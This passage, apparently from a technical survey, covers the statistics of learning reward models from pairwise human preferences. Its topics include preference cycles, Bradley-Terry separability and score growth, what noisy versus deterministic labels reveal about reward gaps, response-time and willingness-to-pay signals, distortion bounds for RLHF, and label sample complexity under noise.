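*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward function can reproduce the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that, with at least three raters whose rankings are drawn from a broad family of distributions, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 very quickly as the number of responses to a prompt grows. This second result has little bearing on a dataset with two or four responses per prompt, where cycles are rarer or impossible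 to observe. Avoiding cycles is also not enough for Bradley-Terry to fit, because the model requires the log-odds of preferring A to C to equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C.

When each pair is labelled only once, a cycle may be noise. Three equally good responses labelled by coin toss form a cycle a quarter of the time. If their true scores are instead spaced 1 apart, Bradley-Terry raters produce a cycle 13% of the time. Finding out whether the preferences themselves are cyclic requires labelling each pair repeatedly.

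Language models acting as judges also produce cycles. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found them even with GPT-4o, then a leading model. *ELSPR* (2025) finds them by looking for strongly connected groups among the responses to each question. Researchers who treat cycles as noise often remove them, and the 2024 method combines several judges and removes labels until no cycle is left. This makes the order clearer, but it also removes labels that kept the gaps between scores finite. A model with a free score per response then separates the remaining data completely, so the analyst needs some other limit on the size of the scores.

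If repeated labels confirm a cycle, a different model is necessary. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a model that scores each pair of responses jointly, and the score changes sign when the two swap places. This model can represent cycles, and it predicted cyclic preferences better than a Bradley-Terry reward model on datasets built from UltraFeedback, a collection of rated responses.

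### One pair per prompt and shared parameters

Preference datasets for language models have far fewer comparisons per item than a sports league. Sun and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, by contrast, each response appears in one comparison, so $N$ responses have only $N/2$ labels. The win graph for each prompt is then a single arrow. If every response had its own free score, every fitted score gap would be infinite, and labels on other prompts would not change that.

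A reward model avoids this because its parameters are shared. In a linear reward $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$ with features $\phi$ and weights $w$, each label $i$ has a feature difference $z_i$, chosen minus rejected. The data are separable if some $w$ makes $w\cdot z_i > 0$ for every label. The fit is finite and unique exactly when no nonzero $w$ satisfies $w\cdot z_i \ge 0$ for every label, which a linear program can check. If each item has its own feature and one score is fixed, this condition reduces to Ford's.

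Labels from unrelated prompts can now oppose each other. Suppose a linear reward has two features, detail and politeness:

| Prompt | Chosen minus rejected: detail | Chosen minus rejected: politeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |

Labels 1 and 2 require both weights to be positive, and label 3 requires their sum to be negative, so the model cannot reproduce all three labels, even though no pair has opposite labels and no graph has a cycle. The best fit sets both weights to zero. Without prompt 3, the data would be separable and both weights would grow without limit. The rater might have chosen the shorter, blunter answer to prompt 3 for a good reason that the features do not record, such as its accuracy. Adding accuracy as a feature could make the data separable again.

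Separability therefore depends on both the labels and the model class. A linear model with $d$ features can reproduce any labels, even random ones, on up to $d$ pairs whose feature differences are linearly independent. A reward model whose last layer takes 4,096 inputs could typically do this for about 4,000 pairs by training only that layer. Training the whole network makes the model far more flexible.

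There is no linear program for a full neural network. A practical substitute is to keep training without regularisation and see whether accuracy on the training labels reaches 100%. If it does, the data are separable. Lower accuracy is inconclusive, because the optimiser may have failed to find the right parameters. Two identical pairs with opposite labels rule out complete separation for any model, but the score gaps for other pairs may still grow without limit.

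### How scores grow during training

Training never reaches an infinite score, so in practice the scores' growth rate matters. If one pair's score gap $\Delta$ can vary freely and no other label opposes the pair's label, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps increases the gap at the rate $\sigma(-\Delta)$. This rate is close to $e^{-\Delta}$ once the gap is large, so the gap grows like the logarithm of training time.

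| Training time | Gap Δ | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.9999 | 0.00010 |

Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the gap. At a training time of 10, the gap is 2.2. A nine-to-one split of labels would give the same gap at convergence, but here it depends only on when training stopped.

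Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result for linear models. On separable data, gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to zero and every gap to infinity, with

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every pair a gap of at least 1, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of $w$ grows without bound, but its direction converges to that of $\hat w$, the maximum-margin direction, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible for weights of a given length. Late in training, pairs with large gaps contribute almost nothing to the gradient, so the pairs with the smallest gaps determine the direction of the weights.

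For example, suppose the chosen response in one pair is more polite by 1 unit, and the chosen response in another is more detailed by 2 units. The shortest weight vector that gives both pairs a gap of 1 has a weight of 1 on politeness and 0.5 on detail, so the ratio of the two weights settles at 2 to 1. Nobody compared politeness with detail, so this ratio comes from the units of the features and from the algorithm. Measuring detail on a different scale would change it.

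The loss shrinks like $1/t$, but the direction's distance from its limit shrinks only like $1/\log t$, so halving that distance can mean going from a thousand steps to a million. Soudry and colleagues also warn that the maximum-margin result is specific to gradient descent, and that adaptive methods such as Adam change the limit. Developers commonly train language models with Adam or its relatives, so it is safer to assume that a reward model's scores will keep growing than that its direction will approach the maximum-margin one.

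As scores grow, the loss on held-out labels can rise while accuracy stays the same. The loss on a held-out pair that the model orders wrongly increases as its gap widens, roughly in proportion to $\log t$, while correctly ordered pairs have little loss left to reduce. Zhu and colleagues similarly observe that a reward model's test loss can rise after one pass over the data, and they attribute this to rarely compared responses whose estimated gaps are far too large. Their proof gives every response its own free score, so it shows that rare comparisons can cause the problem, but not that they are the main cause in neural reward models.

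Hong and colleagues measured how reward gaps grew in 3-billion-parameter reward models trained for one pass over 51,200 pairs with computed labels. The length of the final layer's weight vector barely changed. The distance between the internal states of the chosen and rejected responses increased steadily, and so did its spread across pairs. This measurement alone does not show that the data were separable, because the gaps start near zero and would grow somewhat on any dataset.

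Their remedy penalises the square of the average reward in each training batch. This reduced the spread of the internal states and improved agreement with ArmoRM on unseen prompts and responses, but it does not by itself make the fit finite. With one pair per prompt, a flexible enough model can give every chosen response a reward of $+c$ and every rejected one $-c$, which keeps the average at zero however large $c$ becomes.

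## What deterministic labels do and do not reveal about the reward

Labels from a rater who never errs contain less information about the size of reward gaps than labels from a rater who errs in a known pattern. Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of either 1, 2 and 10 or 1, 9 and 10. In both cases, an error-free rater prefers C to both A and B, and B to A, so no number of labels can show whether B is nearly as bad as A or nearly as good as C. A Bradley-Terry rater picks the worse response more often when the gap is small, so with enough labels, the error rates would distinguish the two cases.

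| Choice | Error-free rater, both cases | Bradley-Terry rater, rewards 1, 2, 10 | Bradley-Terry rater, rewards 1, 9, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 100% | 73.1% | 99.97% |
| C over B | 100% | 99.97% | 73.1% |
| C over A | 100% | 99.99% | 99.99% |

If responses A, B and C have rewards of 1, 2 and 10, about 27% of labels comparing A and B favour the worse response. If the rewards are 1, 9 and 10, the wrong labels are mostly between B and C instead, which shows that B and C have similar rewards.

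Errors help only if their rate depends on the gap. Under the constant-flip model, B's position would remain unknown.

### Noisy and noiseless comparisons

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves general versions of this result. It covers tasks with many steps, where each step earns a reward and a labeller compares two stretches of behaviour by their total reward. For each kind of data, it shows which reward functions can't be told apart even with unlimited data.

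If the labeller follows Bradley-Terry, comparisons of all possible stretches determine the reward of every step that can occur. This is because inverting the sigmoid turns each choice probability into a difference in total reward, as Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. If the labeller compares only complete runs, the comparisons determine the total rewards up to a constant, but not how each total divides among the steps. That is still enough to find the best policy, which depends only on the totals.

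If the labeller is noiseless, multiplying every reward by a positive constant never changes a label. In some tasks, the same is true of any change that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero. In other tasks, the labels reveal more because rewards add up along a sequence. Someone who prefers one step of type C to four of type B, but six of type B to one of type C, has shown that C is worth between four and six times as much as B. A language model's response usually gets a single reward for the whole text, so ordinary preference labels don't compare sums like these.

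Noiseless choices between gambles can also reveal how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. Suppose an error-free rater who maximises average reward can have either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. The toss is worth 5.5 on average, so the rater accepts it if B is worth 2 and refuses it if B is worth 9. This one label distinguishes the two cases, which no number of deterministic labels comparing single responses could do. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless choices between all such gambles determine total rewards up to an additive constant and a positive scale factor.

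### A safe action against a gamble

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example in which a lack of information about preference strength leads to the wrong decision. An agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that yields a win of $r_{\text{win}}$ or a loss of 10 with equal probability. The risky action is worth $(r_{\text{win}}-10)/2$ on average, so it is better exactly when $r_{\text{win}}$ exceeds 10.

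Labellers see the outcomes in pairs. If they make no errors, they prefer the win to the safe outcome and the safe outcome to the loss, whatever positive value the win has. The gamble is worth $+0.5$ if the win is worth 11 and $-0.5$ if the win is worth 9. Both values of the win fit the labels perfectly, so a learner can reproduce every label and still choose the wrong action.

With Bradley-Terry labels, an analyst could tell whether the gamble is worth taking, even without knowing the inverse temperature $\alpha$. It is worth taking exactly when people choose the win over the safe outcome more often than they choose the safe outcome over the loss. At $\alpha = 0.1$, people choose the safe outcome over the loss 73.1% of the time, and they choose the win over the safe outcome 75.0% of the time if the win is worth 11 and 71.1% if it is worth 9. At $\alpha = 1$, the same test depends on errors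 rarer than one in 8,000 labels, so in practice nearly deterministic labels are little better than fully deterministic ones.

A second example from Knox and colleagues involves no chance. Suppose an agent can take either a two-step route or a single step that ends the task with a reward of −3, and labellers compare single steps. Their labels show only that each step of the longer route has a reward above −3. The longer route is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1, but worse if each has a reward of −2.

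Knox and colleagues propose that labellers judge decisions instead of outcomes. In their regret model, people prefer behaviour that is closer to the best possible decisions, so they would favour the risky action when the win exceeds 10, even if that action happened to lose. Error-free labels of this kind identify the best policy, but the labeller must already recognise a good decision, which may be what the developer hoped to learn from the labels.

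### When the order is enough

Knowing how the responses in a fixed set rank by reward is enough to pick the best one. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses this task under both kinds of label, taking a known "gold" reward as the truth. Deterministic labels reveal the ranking directly. With Bradley-Terry labels, each response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the top scorer's expected shortfall relative to the best response shrinks to zero as the number of responses grows.

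Finding the order also requires weaker assumptions than measuring gaps. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) gives a ranking method that works for a broad family of noise distributions, without knowing which one applies. The method assumes only that a gap of a given size moves the choice probability at least a minimum distance from one half.

The optimal policy for RLHF with a KL penalty depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, not just their order. The next table shows how much the gaps affect the policy for the three responses when the reference policy gives each a probability of one third.

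| KL coefficient β | Rewards 1, 2, 10: probability of B | Probability of C | Rewards 1, 9, 10: probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.9995 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

When the penalty is very weak, both policies nearly always produce C, so the preference strength missing from the labels hardly matters. A stronger penalty makes the right probability of B differ greatly between the two cases, even though their error-free labels are the same.

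Judging trade-offs between prompts also requires knowing how strong the preferences are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares a model that corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, with a model that improves the answers to two other prompts by 0.2 each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only win-or-lose labels can always choose the better model. In their proof, two developers agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree on which prompts matter more. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm chooses the same model for both, even though they prefer different models. Trade-offs between prompts also occur in training. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, 27% ended with a higher loss than they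 started with, although the average loss fell.

In principle, this theorem does not apply to repeated Bradley-Terry labels, because they measure gaps on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that those gaps measure importance. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives both pairs similar gaps.

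### How much of the strength comes from the assumptions

The spelling example is one case of a general objection. Bradley-Terry infers the strength of a preference from how inconsistent the choices are, so the result depends on the assumed link between the two. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that without assumptions about the noise, choices reveal nothing about preferences, not even their order. Suppose the difference someone perceives between $x$ and $y$ is $+1$ 70% of the time and $-4$ the other 30%. This person chooses $x$ 70% of the time, but the difference averages $-0.5$, so they value $y$ more on average.

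Bradley-Terry rules out this case by assuming symmetric noise. It also assumes a particular curve relating reward gaps to preference rates. The rates of 73.1% and 99.97% in the opening table imply gaps in the ratio 1 to 8 under the logistic curve, but 1 to 5.5 under the Gaussian curve of the Thurstone model. The gap for the third pair must equal the sum of the other two, so labels for that pair could in principle show which curve fits better. However, A should beat C once in about 8,100 labels under the logistic curve and once in about 34,000 under the Gaussian, a difference too small to detect in most datasets.

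Even with the right curve, the scale of the rewards cannot be separated from the inverse temperature. In an example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, halving either one lowers the share of correct labels on a pair from 90% to 75%. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) builds a reward from several weighted components and removes the ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to one. The labels can then determine the relative weights if the pairs vary enough, but the overall scale is a convention.

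A single unknown scale $\alpha$ does little harm in practice. It doesn't change the ratio of two gaps, and the gamble with the win and the loss depends only on that ratio. In RLHF, the developer can adjust $\beta$ to compensate for an unknown $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ that differs from pair to pair is harmful.

Xing analyses that situation with a model in which the log-odds of choosing $y$ are

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = d + a\,\Delta.$$

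Here $a \ge 0$ measures the rater's attention to the difference in reward, and $d$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for the first response or for confident prose. Both can vary between pairs. Xing proves that choice frequencies cannot separate reward, attention and defaults, because for any proposed rewards and attention levels, setting $d$ to whatever remains of the log-odds reproduces the data exactly.

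Suppose all defaults are zero. The frequencies in the opening table came from rewards of 1, 2 and 10, but they also fit rewards of 1, 9 and 10 if attention is 1/8 for the pair A and B, 8 for B and C, and 1 for A and C. With suitable attention values, they fit any rewards in the same order. So if attention can vary freely, noisy labels reveal no more about the reward than deterministic labels do. If the defaults are also unrestricted, noisy labels do not reveal even the order of the rewards.

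Uneven attention can often be detected because it stops the log-odds from summing to zero around a cycle of comparisons. In 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 32 language models, Xing found that no set of scores could represent 4.2% of the squared log-odds, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing notes that pooling votes across people and prompts could also produce it. Some biases create no such inconsistency. If raters consistently favour familiar formats, the bias can add up across pairs just as reward does, and the Bradley-Terry fit includes it in the reward.

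Noisy Bradley-Terry labels reveal reward gaps only if label inconsistency depends on the gap in the same way for every pair. An analyst who cannot defend that assumption needs another source of information about preference strength.

### Measuring strength more directly

#### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is much better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to recover the order of two options without assuming symmetric noise. Suppose people choose $x$ with probability $p > 1/2$. Let $F_x(t)$ be the share of choices of $x$ made within time $t$, and $F_y(t)$ the same for $y$. If

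$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for all } t,$$

then $x$ is at least as good as $y$. In the example with differences of $+1$ and $-4$, the choices of $y$ come from the larger difference and are faster. The condition fails, and the analyst avoids wrongly concluding that $x$ is better.

With a fuller model of the decision, response times also reveal the size of the gap. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence drifts towards the better response at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations, and the person decides when it reaches $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$. The choice probability is then $\sigma(\Delta)$, as in Bradley-Terry. If we record a choice of $y$ as $+1$ and a choice of $y'$ as $-1$, the averages are

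$$\text{mean choice} = \tanh(\Delta/2), \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}.$$

Dividing the mean label, coded as ±1, by twice the mean response time gives the reward gap $\Delta$ exactly. In the model's units, the mean response time is 0.231 for a gap of 1, 0.062 for a gap of 8 and 0.056 for a gap of 9. Labels almost never conflict at gaps of 8 and 9, but the mean response times still differ by about 12%.

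*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that response times cost almost nothing to collect. But the times also include reading the responses, and some people are slower than others. Kaufmann and colleagues try to limit these problems by comparing times only within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons. Their method trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the comparisons where the preference looks stronger within each group. In simulations, it needed 61% to 83% as much data as an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to reach the same accuracy.

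Response times did not help on MultiPref, the dataset with four annotators per pair. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the relationship between response time and preference strength.

#### Graded answers and anchors

Annotators can also report the strength of a preference, for example by marking it as "slight" or "clear". In the same experiment, using these reports improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among the four annotators improved it by 3.0 points. Measuring agreement requires several labels per pair, so this result supports collecting them, but people can agree unanimously on something unimportant.

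Another option is to ask about each response separately. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own average reward and amount of noise. Pairwise labels alone cannot identify these values, so the paper adds two anchor questions, which ask whether a response exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Under Gaussian noise, its average reward is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. The thresholds supply the unit that pairwise labels lack, if people apply them consistently.

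#### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. An improvement worth \$5 should then count as much as five improvements worth \$1, which is not true of points on a five-point scale. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, and labellers reported that each took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

Training uses a variant of DPO. If $w$ is the stated payment for moving from one response to the other, the loss on a pair is $(\beta h - w)^2$, with $h$ measured in the same direction. This loss is smallest at $h = w/\beta$, whereas the ordinary DPO loss on a pair whose labels never conflict keeps falling as $h$ grows.

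In one experiment, two policies differed on only three prompts, so labellers could say which they preferred overall. Training with payments favoured the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. After full training runs on the payment data, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6% with payments and 51.1% with DPO). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted examples by stated payment, the figures were 56.7% with payments and 52.8% with DPO. DPO did better on differences of style, by 66.7% to 55.6%. We would expect this pattern if payments shift training towards larger improvements.

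The payments were hypothetical, so people could name any sum without losing money. Whitfill and Slocum also divided each labeller's answers by the standard deviation of those answers to make labellers comparable. This corrects for differences in wealth and in how people use numbers, but it also removes any real difference in how much they care.

### What missing strength costs a population

When people disagree, as noted earlier, pooled labels mostly record how many prefer a response, not how strongly. Gölz and colleagues measure the resulting loss with a quantity called distortion. Each person assigns every response a utility between 0 and 1 and answers comparisons by a Bradley-Terry model with inverse temperature $\alpha$. Distortion is

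$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any allowed policy achieves}}{\text{average utility of the learned policy}},$$

in the worst case over populations and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means that people may get only a fifth of the average utility they could have had.

If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

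$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\alpha}}{1-e^{-\alpha}}$$

when there are many responses. The proof balances a small group with strong preferences against a large group with weak ones. For example, let $\alpha = 10$. About 4.8% of people give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and the others 0.01. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but the sigmoid flattens out, so it shifts a person's choice probability only 20 times as far. The two groups cancel and every pair splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.048 and the others 0.0095, a ratio of 5, but the labels are all coin tosses and cannot show which response is special.

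Without a KL constraint, RLHF chooses the response with the highest Borda score, which is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Gölz and colleagues proved that RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the unavoidable amount. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved a bound of twice the unavoidable amount when every pair counts equally, which is tighter once $\alpha$ exceeds about 3.8. The table uses the smaller of the two bounds.

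| Inverse temperature α | Consistency of the strongest possible preference | Unavoidable distortion | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 10.0 |
| 20 | all but 1 in 485 million | 10.0 | 20.0 |

Gölz and colleagues also show that for large $\alpha$, RLHF's worst case is at least about $\alpha$, so the last column is nearly exact there. Both kinds of loss keep growing as individual choices become more deterministic. In the classical voting model, where people rank options without error, the Borda rule's loss has no finite limit.

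Replacing the vote shares with majority results doesn't necessarily weaken this guarantee. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper limit for the Copeland rule, which picks the response that beats the most others by majority vote. A dataset that keeps only majority labels can therefore still be enough to choose a reasonable winner, if it covers every pair and the individual votes were noisy.

A KL constraint can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with $\alpha$. In the construction by Gölz and colleagues, response c appears in almost all comparisons, but the reference policy almost never produces it. Nearly everyone gives c a utility of 1, a a utility of $1/\alpha$ and b a utility of 0, while a tiny minority likes only b. At $\alpha = 10$, a minority of one person in 5,000 is enough to make b beat c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher fitted reward than a. The constraint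 keeps the policy away from c, and the policy chooses b over a. The average utility is 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b, so the distortion is about 500.

This example depends on a severe mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the exponential case can be when the two distributions match. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analyse this mismatch in more detail for RLHF with clipped rewards, and defend RLHF as a decent way to maximise average utility. If pairs are sampled in a correlated way, so that some responses are compared mostly with particular others, the distortion of standard RLHF is unbounded even at a fixed $\alpha$.

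Nash learning from human feedback avoids the exponential loss. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time, and it does not fit a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the unavoidable amount in the table, with or without a KL constraint.

Going below that amount requires more information about each person. If each person answered every comparison many times, the analyst could use the inconsistencies in their answers to estimate their utilities up to a constant, then average utilities across people instead of votes. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats per person this takes, and notes that even platforms with many users may struggle to get repeated answers from any one of them. The method also needs $\alpha$ to be the same for everyone, because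 otherwise people who answer more consistently would appear to have stronger preferences.

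## How many labels are needed at a given noise level

Predicting which of two new responses is better requires a different number of labels than learning the reward itself, including how far apart the responses are. Near-ties are the hardest pairs to order, but their labels provide the most information about the size of a gap.

Ge and colleagues study both prediction and recovery for a linear reward $w\cdot\phi(x,y)$ with $d$ features. The features lie between 0 and 1, and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so no reward gap exceeds 1 and the scale of the reward is known in advance. Prediction error is the share of new pairs on which the learned reward is higher for the response with the lower true reward. Recovery error is the squared distance between the learned and true weights.

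Their results use the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The developer chooses an error limit $\varepsilon$ (not a flip rate here) and a failure probability $\delta$. A class of rewards is PAC learnable if some number of labels $n(\varepsilon,\delta)$ is enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The same number must work for every true reward in the class and every distribution of pairs, and the results depend heavily on the requirement that it work for every distribution. Learning is efficient if this number grows at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and $d$.

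### Predicting the better response

Error-free labels make prediction easy. The learner can pick any weights that reproduce all the labels, which a linear program finds quickly. Weights that misorder more than 5% of pairs would reproduce 200 error-free labels with a probability of at most $0.95^{200}$, or about 1 in 29,000. Ruling out all bad weights at once takes more labels, on the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

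With 100 features and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5%, this is about 2,100, leaving out constants.

The guarantee no longer holds under Bradley-Terry noise. Suppose every pair in the dataset is the same near-tie, with one response ahead by 0.01 on detail and behind by 0.01 on politeness. The gap is +0.01 if only detail matters and −0.01 if only politeness matters. Labellers choose the better response 50.25% of the time, so identifying it with 95% confidence takes about 108,000 labels. With a gap of 0.001, it takes about 11 million.

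Ge and colleagues conclude from this kind of example that the number of labels needed can grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. Their argument supports the stronger conclusion that no fixed number of labels is enough for every distribution, because any given number is too small for a close enough pair. The same holds for the Thurstone model.

The error measure counts a misordered near-tie as a full mistake, but a policy that picks the worse response in the example loses only 0.01 in reward. Developers who care about the reward lost can therefore tolerate many such mistakes.

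Ge and colleagues prove that learning to predict is again efficient if near-ties are not too common and the features are "well-behaved". The first condition, called Tsybakov noise, limits the share of pairs whose error chance is close to one half. The second means roughly that the distribution of the features has no sharp spikes, no holes near the centre and no heavy tails.

The published proof needs some repairs. Under Bradley-Terry, a label's error chance is at least $\tfrac12 - t$ exactly when the size of the gap is at most $|\mathrm{logit}(\tfrac12 - t)|$, where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The proof therefore needs an upper limit on this size. The paper shows that $\mathrm{logit}(x) \le 4x-2$ for $x$ up to one half, but both sides are negative there, so the inequality gives a lower limit on the size instead. For $t$ up to $\tfrac14$, a correct bound is

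$$\left|\mathrm{logit}\left(\tfrac12 - t\right)\right| = \log\frac{\tfrac12+t}{\tfrac12-t} \le 4.4\,t.$$

The left side is convex in $t$, zero at $t=0$ and equal to $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ at $t = \tfrac14$, so it stays below the straight line between these points. Larger values of $t$ need no bound, because a large enough constant $A$ in the Tsybakov condition covers them.

The proof must also show that few pairs have small gaps. It projects the two responses' features onto $(w^*, w^*)$, where $w^*$ is the true weight vector. This gives the sum of the two rewards, and the inequality the proof uses to relate the sum to the gap is in the wrong direction. Projecting onto $(-w^*, w^*)$ gives the gap itself. The paper's upper bound on the share of pairs with small gaps also rises above 1 as the gap shrinks, because the proof narrows the range of the other coordinates at the same time. Keeping that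 range wide makes the share roughly proportional to the gap, as the theorem requires.

The conclusion still holds with these changes, but it does not give a usable label count, because the number of labels is a power of $d/\varepsilon$ with an unspecified constant in the exponent.

### Recovering the weights

Ge and colleagues prove that no finite number of error-free labels can guarantee accurate weights. They use an example in which one response in every pair is better on all features. Because no weight is negative, that response always has the higher reward, so a learner can predict every error-free label without knowing anything else about the weights. The labels are the same whether the reward depends only on detail or only on politeness, so they can't be used to tell which weights are correct.

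The stated result covers every error limit below 1, but the proof covers only limits below one half. With two features, guessing equal weights always keeps the squared distance at or below 0.5, without any labels.

Bradley-Terry labels on the same pairs are enough to recover the weights, as long as the pairs differ in how far ahead the better response is on each feature. If a lead on detail produces fewer labels favoring the worse response than an equal lead on politeness, detail has the larger weight. This assumes that labels become more consistent as the reward gap grows.

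Choosing which pairs to compare also solves the problem. Suppose the true weights are 0.7 on detail and 0.3 on politeness, and the rater makes no errors. The learner first compares a full unit of detail with a full unit of politeness. The rater picks detail, so the weight on detail is above 0.5. The learner then compares a third of a unit of detail with a full unit of politeness. The rater picks politeness, so the weight on detail is below 0.75. Each answer cuts the remaining range roughly in half. Ge and colleagues prove that about $d\log(\sqrt d/\varepsilon)$ such questions are enough, where $\varepsilon$ is now the distance from the true weights. For ten features and a distance of 0.05, this is about 50 questions.

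For noisy raters, the algorithm repeats each question and takes the majority answer. This takes many labels because the search is designed to move towards near-ties. In the same example, the last questions can involve gaps of about 0.017, and each needs 57,600 repeats times a logarithmic factor. The theorem gives this figure as the total for all questions, but the algorithm needs that many repeats for every question.

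Majority voting also wastes information here, because it keeps only the winner and discards the vote share. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model uses the shares and needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels in total when the pairs vary in every feature. Under Bradley-Terry noise, choosing pairs therefore helps mainly by ensuring this variation. This is harder for language models than in the theory, which assumes that the developer can produce a response with any desired features.

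### What random flips cost

Flips add to the number of labels in a predictable way, because they multiply the signal by $1-2\eta$, as shown earlier. With labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, the random error in an average of $n$ labels is at most $1/\sqrt n$. To keep the signal equally large relative to the error, $\sqrt n$ must grow by $1/(1-2\eta)$, and $n$ must grow by

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

This factor is exact for near-ties. For measuring the gap on a clearer pair, with $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ and $q = \eta + (1-2\eta)p$, the factor is

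$$\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)\,(1-2\eta)^2},$$

which is larger because labels on a clear pair have little randomness until flips add some. Both formulas assume that the analyst knows $\eta$.

| Flip rate η | Label cost for a near-tie | Label cost for measuring a gap of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 0.3 | 6.3 times | 16 times |
| 0.4 | 25 times | 68 times |
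| 0.45 | 100 times | 276 times |

Reducing the flip rate from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore helps more than doubling the number of labels. At a flip rate of 0.1, eliminating errors helps only as much as collecting 1.6 times as many labels on near-ties, so a developer with careful raters may do better to collect more data.

Published bounds contain the same square. *On Biased Random Walks, Corrupted Intervals, and Learning Under Adversarial Design* (2020) considers the simplest learning problem, finding a cut-off on a single scale, and proves that on the order of $\log^2(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon(1-2\eta)^2)$ labels are enough when the examples are spread evenly. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) proves that a class of complexity $d$ requires at least on the order of

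$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\,(1-2\eta)^2}$$

labels, even for a learner with a quantum computer. A quantum learner can do anything an ordinary one can, so the limit applies to both, and no better algorithm will remove the square.

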